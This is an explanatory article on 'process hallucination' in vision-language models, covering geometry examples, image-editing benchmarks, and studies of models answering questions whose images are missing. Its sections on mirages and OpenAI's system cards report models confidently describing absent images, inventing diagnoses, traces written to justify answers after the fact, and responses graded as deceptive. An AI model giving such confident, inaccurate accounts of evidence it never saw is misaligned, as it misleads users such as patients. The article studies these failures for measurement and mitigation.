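# Process hallucination: when a model reasons from background knowledge and does not check the image

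## What is a process hallucination?

A process hallucination is an error in an AI model's step-by-step reasoning, in which a step treats a claim about the supplied evidence as established when the model filled it in from background knowledge. The final answer may be right or wrong. Most of the research concerns vision-language models, language models that take images as well as text, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

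A simple invented example from school geometry shows the error. A figure has three points, A, B and C, on a circle with centre O, with C on the longer arc between A and B. The figure labels angle AOB as 160° and angle A of triangle ABC as 35°, and the task is to find angle B. The model writes "AB is a diameter, so angle C is 90°", subtracts 90 and 35 from 180, and answers 55°.

It is true that an angle that stands on a diameter is a right angle, but AB is not a diameter. If it were, it would pass through O and angle AOB would be 180°, not the labeled 160°. Angle C is instead half of angle AOB, so C is 80° and B is 180 − 80 − 35 = 65°.

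If the label were 180° and the figure's other labels stayed the same, AB really would be a diameter. A model that wrote the same sentence, still without checking the label, would then get the answer right.

| Label on angle AOB | True angle C | True angle B | Answer from the unchecked step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160° | 80° | 65° | 55° (wrong) |
| 180° | 90° | 55° | 55° (right) |

A grader who marks only final answers will catch the error in the first case but miss it in the second, although the faulty step is worded identically in both.

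Correct answers reached through faulty steps can be very common, at least in hard geometry. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave a small language model (7 billion parameters) problems whose figures they had written out as text. For each of 195 problems that the model had answered correctly at least once, they chose one sampled solution with the correct number and had a stronger model judge its derivation without the answer key. The judge refuted 181 of the 195 derivations and supported 12. Common faults included invented relations and theorems whose premises were not met, and the diameter step is a fault of this kind. Human reviewers checked 20 of the verdicts and agreed with all of them. The rate should not be assumed to apply to vision-language models, because there was no image to check and the problems were unusually hard for the model. About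 12% of the refutations also depended on facts that the text did not fully settle.

Process hallucination also occurs with real images. *GeoThought* (2025), a geometry dataset paper, describes a model that was asked to justify its claim that two angles in a figure were corresponding angles. It defined the term correctly but still misjudged the figure. *PaLMR* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is shown a chart of Pakistan's inflation rate and asked at what level the forecast settles. The model reasons from pandemic supply chains, interest rates and the International Monetary Fund's expectations to an answer of "6-8%", a range that happens to contain the 6.46% printed on the chart.

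### How an image enters the model

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common design with three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. A small network compresses each 2×2 block into one "visual token", a vector the same size as those that represent words. The third part is an ordinary language model. In the previous generation of these models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors join the text in the language model's input, like the vectors for any other token (a word or piece of a word).

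*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports, for example, that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896×896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging reduces these to 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square of 56×56 pixels, so a small label such as "160°" may fall within one or two tokens.

The model produces its output one token at a time. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Li and colleagues write the probability of the whole output as

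$$p_\theta(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, I, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where *x* is the question, *I* the image, *y*₁ to *y*ₘ the tokens of the trace and the answer, and θ the model's weights. The image appears in every factor. So in the literal sense a vision-language model never skips the image: the visual tokens are among its inputs at each word it writes.

The formula does not specify how much a given factor depends on *I*. If swapping the 160° figure for the 180° one hardly changes the probability of "AB is a diameter", that step does not depend on the label, however much computation the network spent on the image. Saying that a model "skipped the check" is shorthand for this missing dependence. The phrase describes behaviour and does not imply intention or laziness.

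The trace may not be what produced the answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a model's internal state may lead straight to an answer through a learned association, with the trace justifying it afterwards. In the circle example, the network might have favoured 55° before it wrote anything about diameters. A process hallucination is therefore a fault in a written step, whether or not that step caused the answer.

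### Priors

A model's prior is the answer it would give from the question and its training, without the image. In the circle example, the prior plausibly comes from textbooks, where a triangle drawn inside a circle often has a diameter as one side.

By the end of 2017, well before models wrote reasoning traces, researchers had documented that priors influence answers to visual questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined the standard dataset for visual question answering (VQA) and found that many of its questions could be answered correctly without the image. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. A model that received only the text of the questions scored 48% overall, while the winner of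 that year's VQA competition, which also received the images, scored 60%.

To fix this, they found a second, similar image with a different answer for as many questions as they could. A model that ignores images must then get one of the two wrong. Existing models lost six to seven percentage points on the new data.

A year later, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues ran a harsher test in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017). They reshuffled the same data so that the usual answer to each type of question differed between training and testing. For example, "white" and "red" were common answers to colour questions in training, but "black" was the most common in the test. The best existing model's accuracy fell from 61% to 34%.

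Those systems chose a short answer and gave no reasons, so a guess was recognizable as one. A model that writes a reasoning trace can make a guess look justified by citing a theorem.

Accuracy still does not distinguish a model that saw the image from one that already knew the answer, as Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. As a control, they withheld the images from six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, so the models needed the images for those questions.

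But that control is too coarse to test single steps. Without the figure, the model in the circle example would also lose the 35° and could not reach 55°. The control would correctly show a heavy dependence on the image, but the diameter step would still be unchecked.

### When does a step count as checked?

A finer test changes one detail at a time. A step counts as checked if it would change when the detail that decides it changes. In the circle example, that detail is the label on angle AOB. A model that checks the label will write that AB is a diameter when the label is 180° but not when it is 160°. If the model writes "AB is a diameter" both times, it did not check the label either time, even though the statement is true at 180°.

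The edit has to be large enough to change the correct conclusion. Changing 160° to 150°, for example, should leave the conclusion "AB is not a diameter" unchanged, so a model should not be faulted for repeating it.

*EVA* (2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucination, requires evidence *E* such that *E* ⊆ *I* and *E* ⇒ *a*, meaning that the evidence comes from the image and implies the answer. Implication alone does not rule out the lucky case, in which the model answers correctly without checking the image. When the label is 180°, the figure implies 55° whether or not the model used the label.

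Two benchmarks from 2026 test models by changing one detail in an image. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 687 pairs of images in which the question stays the same but one small edit changes the correct answer. Among pairs where a model gets at least one image right, its "collapse rate" is the share where it gives the same answer to both. The circle model, which answered 55° twice, would count as a collapse. Of the 24 models tested, Qwen3-VL-235B collapsed on 47.7% of such pairs and GPT-5.5 on 5.8%. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate, 2.9%, but solved both images in only 41.6% of all pairs. A model's answer can change in response to an edit and still be wrong, so a test of whether answers depend on the image also needs a test of correctness.

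Zhu and colleagues look only at final answers. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing reasoning steps in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. They ask a model to explain its answer, edit a visual detail that the explanation cites, and ask again. One model had cited a racket's strings to justify its answer, and it gave the same answer and still cited the strings after an edit replaced them with a solid face. A response passes only if both the answer and the explanation fit the edited image. On a scale from 0 to 1, six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.60.

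A model can give the same answer after an edit without failing the test. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the edit removes the headlights, "car" is still the right answer, but the explanation must no longer mention headlights. A pass shows only that this edit exposed no inconsistency.

The test also does not show why the model failed. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes perceptual failures, in which the model does not extract the deciding detail from the image, from process failures, in which it extracts the detail but gives an answer that does not follow from it. A model that never picked up the 160° and a model that picked it up but still wrote "diameter" could produce identical text. Both would be process hallucinations if the model relied on background knowledge instead of the 160°.

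Simply misreading "160" as "180" would not be a process hallucination, but it would also leave the step unchanged after the edit. Testing a third label, 100°, can help distinguish the two, because a model that habitually assumes diameters should still do so when similar digits should no longer cause a misreading.

### One term, several meanings

The term does not yet have a settled meaning. Li and colleagues, in a paper about training, use "process hallucinations" for cases in which a model reaches the right answer while misperceiving the image. Unlike the meaning used here, theirs leaves out wrong answers and includes simple misreadings. Neither version of the circle example strictly fits their definition, because at 160° the model's answer is wrong, and at 180° it states nothing false about the figure. An undated forum post, *Have others observed models claiming verification or rechecking*,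 uses the phrase for a model's false claim to have rechecked its arithmetic.

Several neighbouring terms overlap with it:

- "Reasoning hallucination", in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), covers any output that looks logically valid but contains faulty or unsupported inferences. A slip in algebra would qualify, with no evidence ignored.
- "Procedural hallucination", in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), means that a model gives the wrong output although an explicit procedure would recover the right one from the prompt. Lucky right answers fall outside it by definition.
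- "Knowledge-driven hallucination" comes from *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) and is the closest relative. It means output that contradicts the source material because the model's general knowledge overrode it. The 160° case fits, and the 180° case does not, because nothing there contradicts the source.

An error counts as process hallucination here only if the unchecked content comes from the model's background knowledge. *ChitraMiti* (2026), a set of geometry problems in Bengali, changed one spatial relation in the written description of a figure but left the figure unchanged. All five models tested became less accurate, by 2 to 12 percentage points. Those models also failed to check a claim against the diagram, but the claim came from the prompt, so the error is related to process hallucination but not an instance of it.

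The evidence that a model fails to check can also be text. In one case in *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of exam-style questions, a model judged an answer option by a rigid general rule instead of the condition stated in the text of the question.

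## How does it differ from factual hallucination and other errors?

Most errors in a reasoning trace can be told apart by asking whether a statement is true, whether the supplied evidence supports it, and whether the trace shows what actually determined the answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 papers and company reports, calls these properties factuality, source faithfulness and process faithfulness.

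A statement can have one of these properties and lack another. If the task is to answer from a particular document, a statement from elsewhere can be factual but unsupported by the document. A correct derivation lacks process faithfulness if the model reached its answer some other way and then wrote the derivation to fit it.

The three questions are not quite enough to identify process hallucination. Suppose the label on angle AOB is 180° and the model writes "AB is a diameter" without checking the figure. The statement is true and the figure supports it. If the model then computes 55° from it, the trace also shows what determined the answer. The unchecked step therefore passes all three questions and fails only a fourth, which is whether the step would change if the label changed. The editing tests are based on this fourth question.

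The table applies all four questions to versions of the circle example. The label is 160° unless otherwise noted, and "either" means the definition of the error does not determine the answer.

| Error | What the model writes | Is it true? | Does the figure support it? | Does the trace show what determined the answer? | Does the step depend on the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | "An angle at the centre is four times the angle at the circle" (it is twice) | No | Not a question for the figure | Either | No need |
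| Perceptual failure | "Angle AOB is 180°", after misreading the label | No | No | Either | Only through a misreading |
| Process failure | "Angle AOB is 160°, and half of that is 70°" | No | No | Either | Yes |
| Process hallucination | "AB is a diameter", without checking the label | No | No | Either | No |
| Process hallucination, label 180° | "AB is a diameter", without checking the label | Yes | Yes | Either | No |
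| Mirage | "The figure labels angle AOB as 160°", when no figure came with the question | No | No figure exists | Either | No |
| Unfaithful explanation | "C is half of 160°, so B is 65°", when the model had recalled 65° from a similar exercise | Yes | Yes | No | Either |

### Where the categories overlap

An error can fit more than one row of the table. If a model writes down the 160° and then treats AB as a diameter anyway, the error is both a process failure and a process hallucination. The slip in the table, where half of 160 becomes 70, is only a process failure because no background knowledge replaced the evidence.

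Under the definition in *Seeing is not Enough*, a process failure occurs only when the final answer differs from the one proper reasoning would give. Suppose a model extracts the 180° label but doesn't use it, and instead assumes a diameter out of habit. It answers 55°, as it would have with proper reasoning, so this is not a process failure under that definition.

Perceptual failures can also overlap with skipped checks. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions that presuppose an object the image does not contain. In one trace, the model first hedged, describing something in the image as "a newspaper or a large magazine", and then located the object without checking that it was there. The question supplied the false premise, so this case is closely related to process hallucination but is not a pure example of it.

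*VERDICT* (2026), which presents a method for verifying reasoning steps, describes a purer case. A model asked to compare heights in a photograph reasoned from how high kites typically fly relative to streetlights, and its answer plainly contradicted the photograph. The model stated this background knowledge in its written reasoning. When a model doesn't, as is often the case, an outside observer may be unable to tell which error occurred.

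Common benchmarks compare a model's captions or answers with images. According to Yu and colleagues, these benchmarks detect disagreement, but do not by themselves show whether the model missed an object or ignored it. Researchers need separate experiments to determine which happened.

Mirages are just as hard to recognise from the text. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports no noticeable differences between the visual descriptions in traces written with an image and those in traces written without one. Someone who has only the trace cannot tell whether a statement such as "the figure labels angle AOB as 160°" came from a figure.

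Reading an explanation is also not enough to tell whether it is unfaithful. To learn whether a step determined the answer, an experimenter has to change the step and see whether the answer changes with it.

Users can locate an error in the reasoning only if the company shows them that part of it. Some products display the full trace, some a summary, and some none of it. A user who sees only "55°" may work out that the answer is wrong, but cannot find the diameter step. Yu and colleagues recommend recording such unseen steps as "unknown" rather than as sound.

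People can disagree about the errors in a trace even when they can read all of it. Two members of their laboratory independently annotated 48 traces. Their agreement was 0.65 on whether a step rested on an unsupported premise, 0.73 on invalid inferences and 0.86 on whether later steps reused an error, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The diameter step at 160° is an unsupported premise, the kind of error the annotators agreed on least.

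A model could write "AB is a diameter" with or without intending to deceive, so the sentence alone is not evidence of deception. Yu and colleagues use "deception" only when there is evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation, which requires experiments that vary the model's incentives or its access to information.

### Why looking up the principle does not expose the error

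A fact-checker reading the circle solution would confirm that an angle on a diameter is a right angle, that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, and that 180 − 90 − 35 = 55. They could not check the only other statement, "AB is a diameter", in a reference work, because it is about this one figure.

The main practical difference between process hallucination and factual hallucination is how a reader can detect them. A reader can catch an invented theorem or citation by looking it up. In a process hallucination the theorem is usually real, and finding it in a textbook may even make the solution look better supported than it is. To find the error, a reader has to check the theorem's premise against the image.

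Comparing the answer with the trace does not help either. In a worked example from Yu and colleagues, a model had to find the remainder when a product of four numbers is divided by 33. It reduced 1024 to 29 instead of 1, got the other three remainders wrong, multiplied all four and answered 27 instead of 3. The answer agreed with the trace because the model calculated it from the wrong remainders. The 55° in the circle example agrees with its trace in the same way.

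The remedies differ as well. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes factual hallucinations mainly to missing or incorrect knowledge. It contrasts them with "logic-based" hallucinations, which arise when a model integrates information badly or draws faulty inferences, even though the content may be factually correct. The circle model does not lack knowledge of geometry, so giving it a geometry textbook would not fix its error. Nor would further reasoning in text, unless the model went back to the figure.

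### The same error without images

Researchers can use business processes to test for this kind of error in text, because most companies handle a sale or a complaint in much the same order. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* defines knowledge-driven hallucination in a way that is close to process hallucination. The paper tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on four business processes with 8 to 24 activities each: a sales order, a booking system, complaint handling and an internal audit.

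The researchers prepared three versions of every process: a standard one, one with the order of the activities reversed, and one with the same structure but shuffled activity names. The reversed sales process opens with an optional order confirmation and ends with the customer's first inquiry. A model received either a written description or a summary of an event log, which records the order in which activities took place, and had to produce a formal diagram of the process.

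They then scored each diagram's similarity to all three versions on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model received a reversed or shuffled source but its diagram most resembled the standard process, they counted the diagram as a clear hallucination. They left out diagrams that resembled none of the versions. Ten models, four processes and two atypical versions of each process make 80 diagrams for each combination of source and prompt.

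| Source | Clear cases, ordinary prompt | Clear cases, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 27 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| Event log | 20 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

The strict prompt told the model to disregard its background knowledge and rely fully on the input. This roughly halved the number of diagrams that reverted to the usual process, but 23 of 160 still did. Without the instruction, a helpful assistant might reasonably take a backwards description for a mistake and correct it. That defence doesn't apply to these 23 diagrams, because the model had been told to follow the input.

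A model can do well on standard written descriptions and still score poorly on altered ones. Under the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average similarity of any model on standard descriptions, 0.80, but scored 0.33 on reversed ones and 0.11 on shuffled ones. The strict prompt raised those scores to only 0.42 and 0.22. It helped OpenAI's o3 more, raising its score from 0.42 to 0.58 on reversed descriptions and from 0.25 to 0.53 on shuffled ones. The researchers found no direct relationship between a model's estimated size and its adherence to the source.

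The 0.80 is hard to interpret because every prompt listed the names of the activities. A model could have arranged them in the usual order while making little use of the description. For a standard process, that order would often be correct, just as assuming a diameter is correct when the label is 180°.

The low scores on atypical sources may also reflect that an unusual process is harder to draw. The counts of diagrams that reverted to the standard order are better evidence that the model relied on background knowledge instead of the source. But they cover only finished diagrams, so they do not show at which step of its reasoning the model stopped using the source.

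### False statements of facts the model knows

A model can also get a fact wrong while reasoning, even if it states the fact correctly when asked directly. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the most common kind of error in two small models with 4 billion parameters each.

They gave the models 2,500 questions from a dataset for training mathematical reasoning. When a final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and classified it as either a conflict with the context or a factual error. For each factual error, the larger model rewrote the fact as a standalone question and asked the small model. The error counted as a gap in knowledge if the small model answered incorrectly; otherwise, the small model had the knowledge but had misstated it while reasoning.

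One of the two models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answered 66.3% of the questions correctly. It misstated a fact it knew in 22.8% of its answers, contradicted the context in 7.1% and lacked the necessary knowledge in 3.8%. Misstatements of known facts therefore made up about 68% of its errors. That share fell to 59% when a different large model judged the same traces, so "most" is safer than the "nearly 70%" that Hu and colleagues report.

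They blame interference from the surrounding reasoning, and a second experiment is consistent with this explanation. Adding irrelevant conditions to grade-school word problems, without changing the solutions, lowered the same model's accuracy from 89.7% to 75.1%.

In the circle example, an error of this kind would be "an angle on a diameter is 60°" from a model that answers 90° when asked directly. A reader could catch it with a reference book. In a process hallucination, the model gives the theorem correctly both in the trace and in isolation. The unsupported sentence, "AB is a diameter", cannot be turned into a standalone question because it has no answer without the figure. Hu and colleagues also searched for faulty steps only where the final answer was wrong, so their count could not include an unsupported step that still led to a correct answer.

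Their remedy was to sample several solutions to each question during training and give more credit to steps that agreed with the other solutions, especially the correct ones. The share of answers that misstated a known fact fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. This works if the model usually gets the fact right. But if the model habitually assumes that AB is a diameter, most of the sampled solutions may share that assumption, and the faulty step then gets credit for agreeing with them. Yu and colleagues make the general point that agreement between samples is weak evidence when the samples share a false premise.

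People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a "semantic illusion". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the term for wrong answers that a model corrects after at least one change to the question's wording, the instructions or the sampling settings. If no such change produces the right answer, they call the error a "confabulation". They found that about ten rewordings were enough to make the labels fairly stable.

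Rewording a question tests whether the model can produce the right answer from what it has, not whether a step depends on the evidence.

### Is "hallucination" the right word?

The meaning of "hallucination" has widened considerably. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in machine translation it first meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models became more capable, it came to mean fluent but factually wrong statements.

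Research on reasoning broadened the term "hallucination" again. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) sorts errors in mathematical reasoning into six types of hallucination: inconsistency with the context, with earlier steps or with the instructions, calculation errors, factual inconsistency, and fabrication. The claim "AB is a diameter" would be a context inconsistency at 160° but would fit none of the six types at 180°. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts omitted reasoning steps and drifting off topic as hallucination, whether or not the response is factually accurate. Newer schemes are not always broader. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses five types, grouped under factuality and faithfulness.

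Mike Caulfield, known for a method of checking claims online, thinks the word "hallucination" has become "nearly worthless". In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in September 2025, Caulfield recalls that it once described made-up claims with no basis in any known source, and complains that people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary. One of his examples is a Google AI answer that misidentified a photograph. The answer had correctly summarized web pages that were wrong, so in his view it was not a hallucination.

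Kim and colleagues want to restrict the word "hallucination" to confident wrong answers. They audited 91 papers with the word in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so.

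Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* objects to the metaphor of hallucination. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, a normally reliable sense has failed him, but nothing in the way a chatbot produces text checks whether the text is true. The metaphor is also awkward for process hallucination because the model may have extracted the 160° correctly.

Liu and colleagues reply that the word "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace, and that the problem is definitions that don't specify their standard of truth. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone testing summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, even though it would pass a test of general knowledge.

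Their solution is to make every test specify a reference world *W*, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy *P* for resolving conflicts between sources. An output *y* to an input *x* is then a hallucination if it contains at least one claim *c* that is false by that standard:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

*C*(*y*) is the set of claims in the output, and *T* assigns each claim the value true, false or unknown. The definition does not cover mistakes such as planning errors, where a model describes a situation correctly and then chooses a bad plan.

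This definition addresses Caulfield's complaint that the word now covers everything, and it suits the 160° case well. If the figure is the reference world and overrides expectations, "AB is a diameter" is false. At 180° the same sentence is true, so by this definition there is no hallucination. Kim and colleagues' stricter rule gives the same result because it exempts any question the model answered correctly on the first attempt.

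When the model guesses correctly without checking the image, critics of the term "process hallucination" have a point, because the model has asserted nothing false and "ungrounded step" would be a more exact name. The argument for using one name for both correct and incorrect guesses is that the model did the same thing in each case, and the name of an error should not depend on whether the guess was correct.

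## What do models do when the image is missing or wrong, and why?

It is hard to tell whether a model checked an image, except when the question comes without one. Anything the model then writes about the figure must come from the question's wording or from background knowledge, so a missing image is the extreme case of process hallucination.

Suppose someone sends the circle problem but forgets to attach the figure. A good response would point out that the figure is missing. If the model instead writes "the figure labels angle AOB as 160°", it has produced a mirage. A mirage is a response that confidently describes an image nobody supplied, or confidently answers a question about it.

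### Questions sent without their images

*MIRAGE*, a paper from Stanford University, introduces a test called Phantom-0 that measures how often this happens. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include medical scans, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. Every question asks about an image that is not provided. A typical example is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The only instruction the researchers added was "Answer based on the image", which they used where a question could also make sense on its own.

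GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The tested models included GPT-5 itself, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them had average mirage rates above 60%.

Next the researchers added an instruction, of a kind common in evaluations, that the model was a helpful vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. With this instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The instruction made most models less likely to point out that the image was missing, perhaps because it implies that one is present.

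A false line of metadata, "Number of attachments: 1", also raised the rates sharply. Models normally noticed a missing image more often in consumer chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but with this line added, the apps did about as badly as the interfaces.

When the image is missing, models can invent specific details. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the celestial object in a missing image, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon. Each cited supposedly visible features, such as Saturn's prominent rings or the ice cap at Mars's south pole.

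In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, with the false attachment line and no image. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, and in some runs the model gave none, but diseases together outnumbered both. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. But if a photograph of a mole failed to upload, the patient might receive a diagnosis of skin cancer with no hint that the model never had the photograph.

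### How much accuracy survives without images

The Stanford group also gave models standard benchmark questions with the images removed. They defined a mirage score for each pair of model and benchmark:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

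The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of 50/80, or 62.5%, even though its guesses did not depend on the wording of the questions.

The average also hides large differences between models. According to counts elsewhere in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (32%) without the images. With them, it answered 69% correctly, which gives a mirage score of 47%. Adding the images raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that, for every pair tested, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them.

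The most extreme result came from Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. Researchers trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

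This model had an advantage over the radiologists because it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. It could learn the benchmark's phrasing and which answers tend to be correct. The result shows that a model can outscore radiologists on this benchmark, and give plausible explanations, without any X-rays, but it is not evidence that a text model can interpret X-rays.

Another experiment tested GPT-5.1 on the same questions without images, using two prompts. The first did not mention that the image was missing. The second said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. The model was less accurate with the second prompt on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse with the second prompt in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

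The researchers suggest that when the model responds as though an image were present, it draws on hidden regularities in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. They acknowledge that they did not observe this mechanism directly. The prompts also differed in that the second asked the model to write down its reason for choosing an answer. Familiarity with the benchmarks probably plays some part, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

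Whatever the mechanism, the finding matters for benchmark design. Designers often look for faulty questions, those a model can answer without the image, by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. If models do better when they aren't told the image is missing, this check will miss some faulty questions.

### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI ran a similar test on its own models by removing the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report OpenAI published with the model, a grader classed 87% of responses from the earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from the reasoning version of GPT-5.

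OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to avoid this fault. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with something important deleted, such as an image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, again using the reasoning versions. This time the test measured whether the model attempted an answer, and OpenAI reported separate figures for prompts with strict and lenient rules about answer format.

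| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, responses classed as deceptive | o3: 87% | GPT-5: 9% |
| December 2025, strict output rules | GPT-5.1: 34.3% | GPT-5.2: 88.8% |
| December 2025, lenient output rules | GPT-5.1: 34.1% | GPT-5.2: 54% |

The two cards describe different measures, so the increase from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 may reflect a change in the test rather than in the models. The score rose again from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and these two scores can be compared fairly because they come from the same test.

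OpenAI attributes that rise partly to prompts such as "Only output an integer". A model that outputs only an integer cannot point out that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the formatting rule. This explains why GPT-5.2 did so much worse under strict rules than under lenient ones, but it does not explain the whole increase. GPT-5.1 faced the same strict prompts, and its rate was almost identical under both sets of rules. Even under lenient rules, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1.

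Over the same period, the share of ordinary ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can therefore be classed as deceptive less often in ordinary use and still get worse at reporting that an image is missing.

It is unclear whether the problem persisted in later models. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, all in 2026. Their vision sections cover only whether a model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images, and they give no figures for missing images. OpenAI also forecast GPT-5.6's behaviour by replaying past ChatGPT conversations, but it excluded those that used more than text.

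The nearest equivalent for GPT-6 Astra is a test that requires a web search when the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, the best GPT-5.6 model failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. That is encouraging, but a model that reliably reports a broken tool can still invent the contents of a missing chart. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than GPT-5.1 when its browsing tool returned errors (9.1% against 9.4%) but much worse when images were missing.

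### Do the questions give away their answers?

A sceptic could reply that high accuracy without images shows that the questions are flawed and shows nothing about the models. If a student passes a reading test without reading the passage, the test is bad, but the student may still read well.

*MIRAGE* does not claim that models never use images. How much accuracy models keep without images depends heavily on the questions. The models that Singla and colleagues tested without images lost most of their accuracy.

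The objection does not apply to Phantom-0 because that test does not measure accuracy. The question cannot contain clues to the number on a licence plate that does not exist.

The Stanford group tried to limit the ordinary benchmarks to questions that require the image. They discarded every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of each benchmark. They then scored all three models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

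| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

On MMMU-Pro, the models still answered about 70% of the remaining questions correctly. They could not answer those questions without the images, so they must have used them. On MicroVQA, they scored 15–23%, close to the 20% expected from random choice among five options, so the images barely helped with the microscopy questions that they could not answer from the text alone.

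The procedure makes these figures look worse than they should for two reasons. First, it counts lucky guesses as leaks. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, so much of what the procedure removed may have been sound. Second, it keeps the questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer, and these are probably harder than average even with the image.

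Swapping the image avoids most of these problems. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express a model's dependence on the image as a quantity they call grounding:

$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid Q, V)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid Q, V')\big)\big]$$

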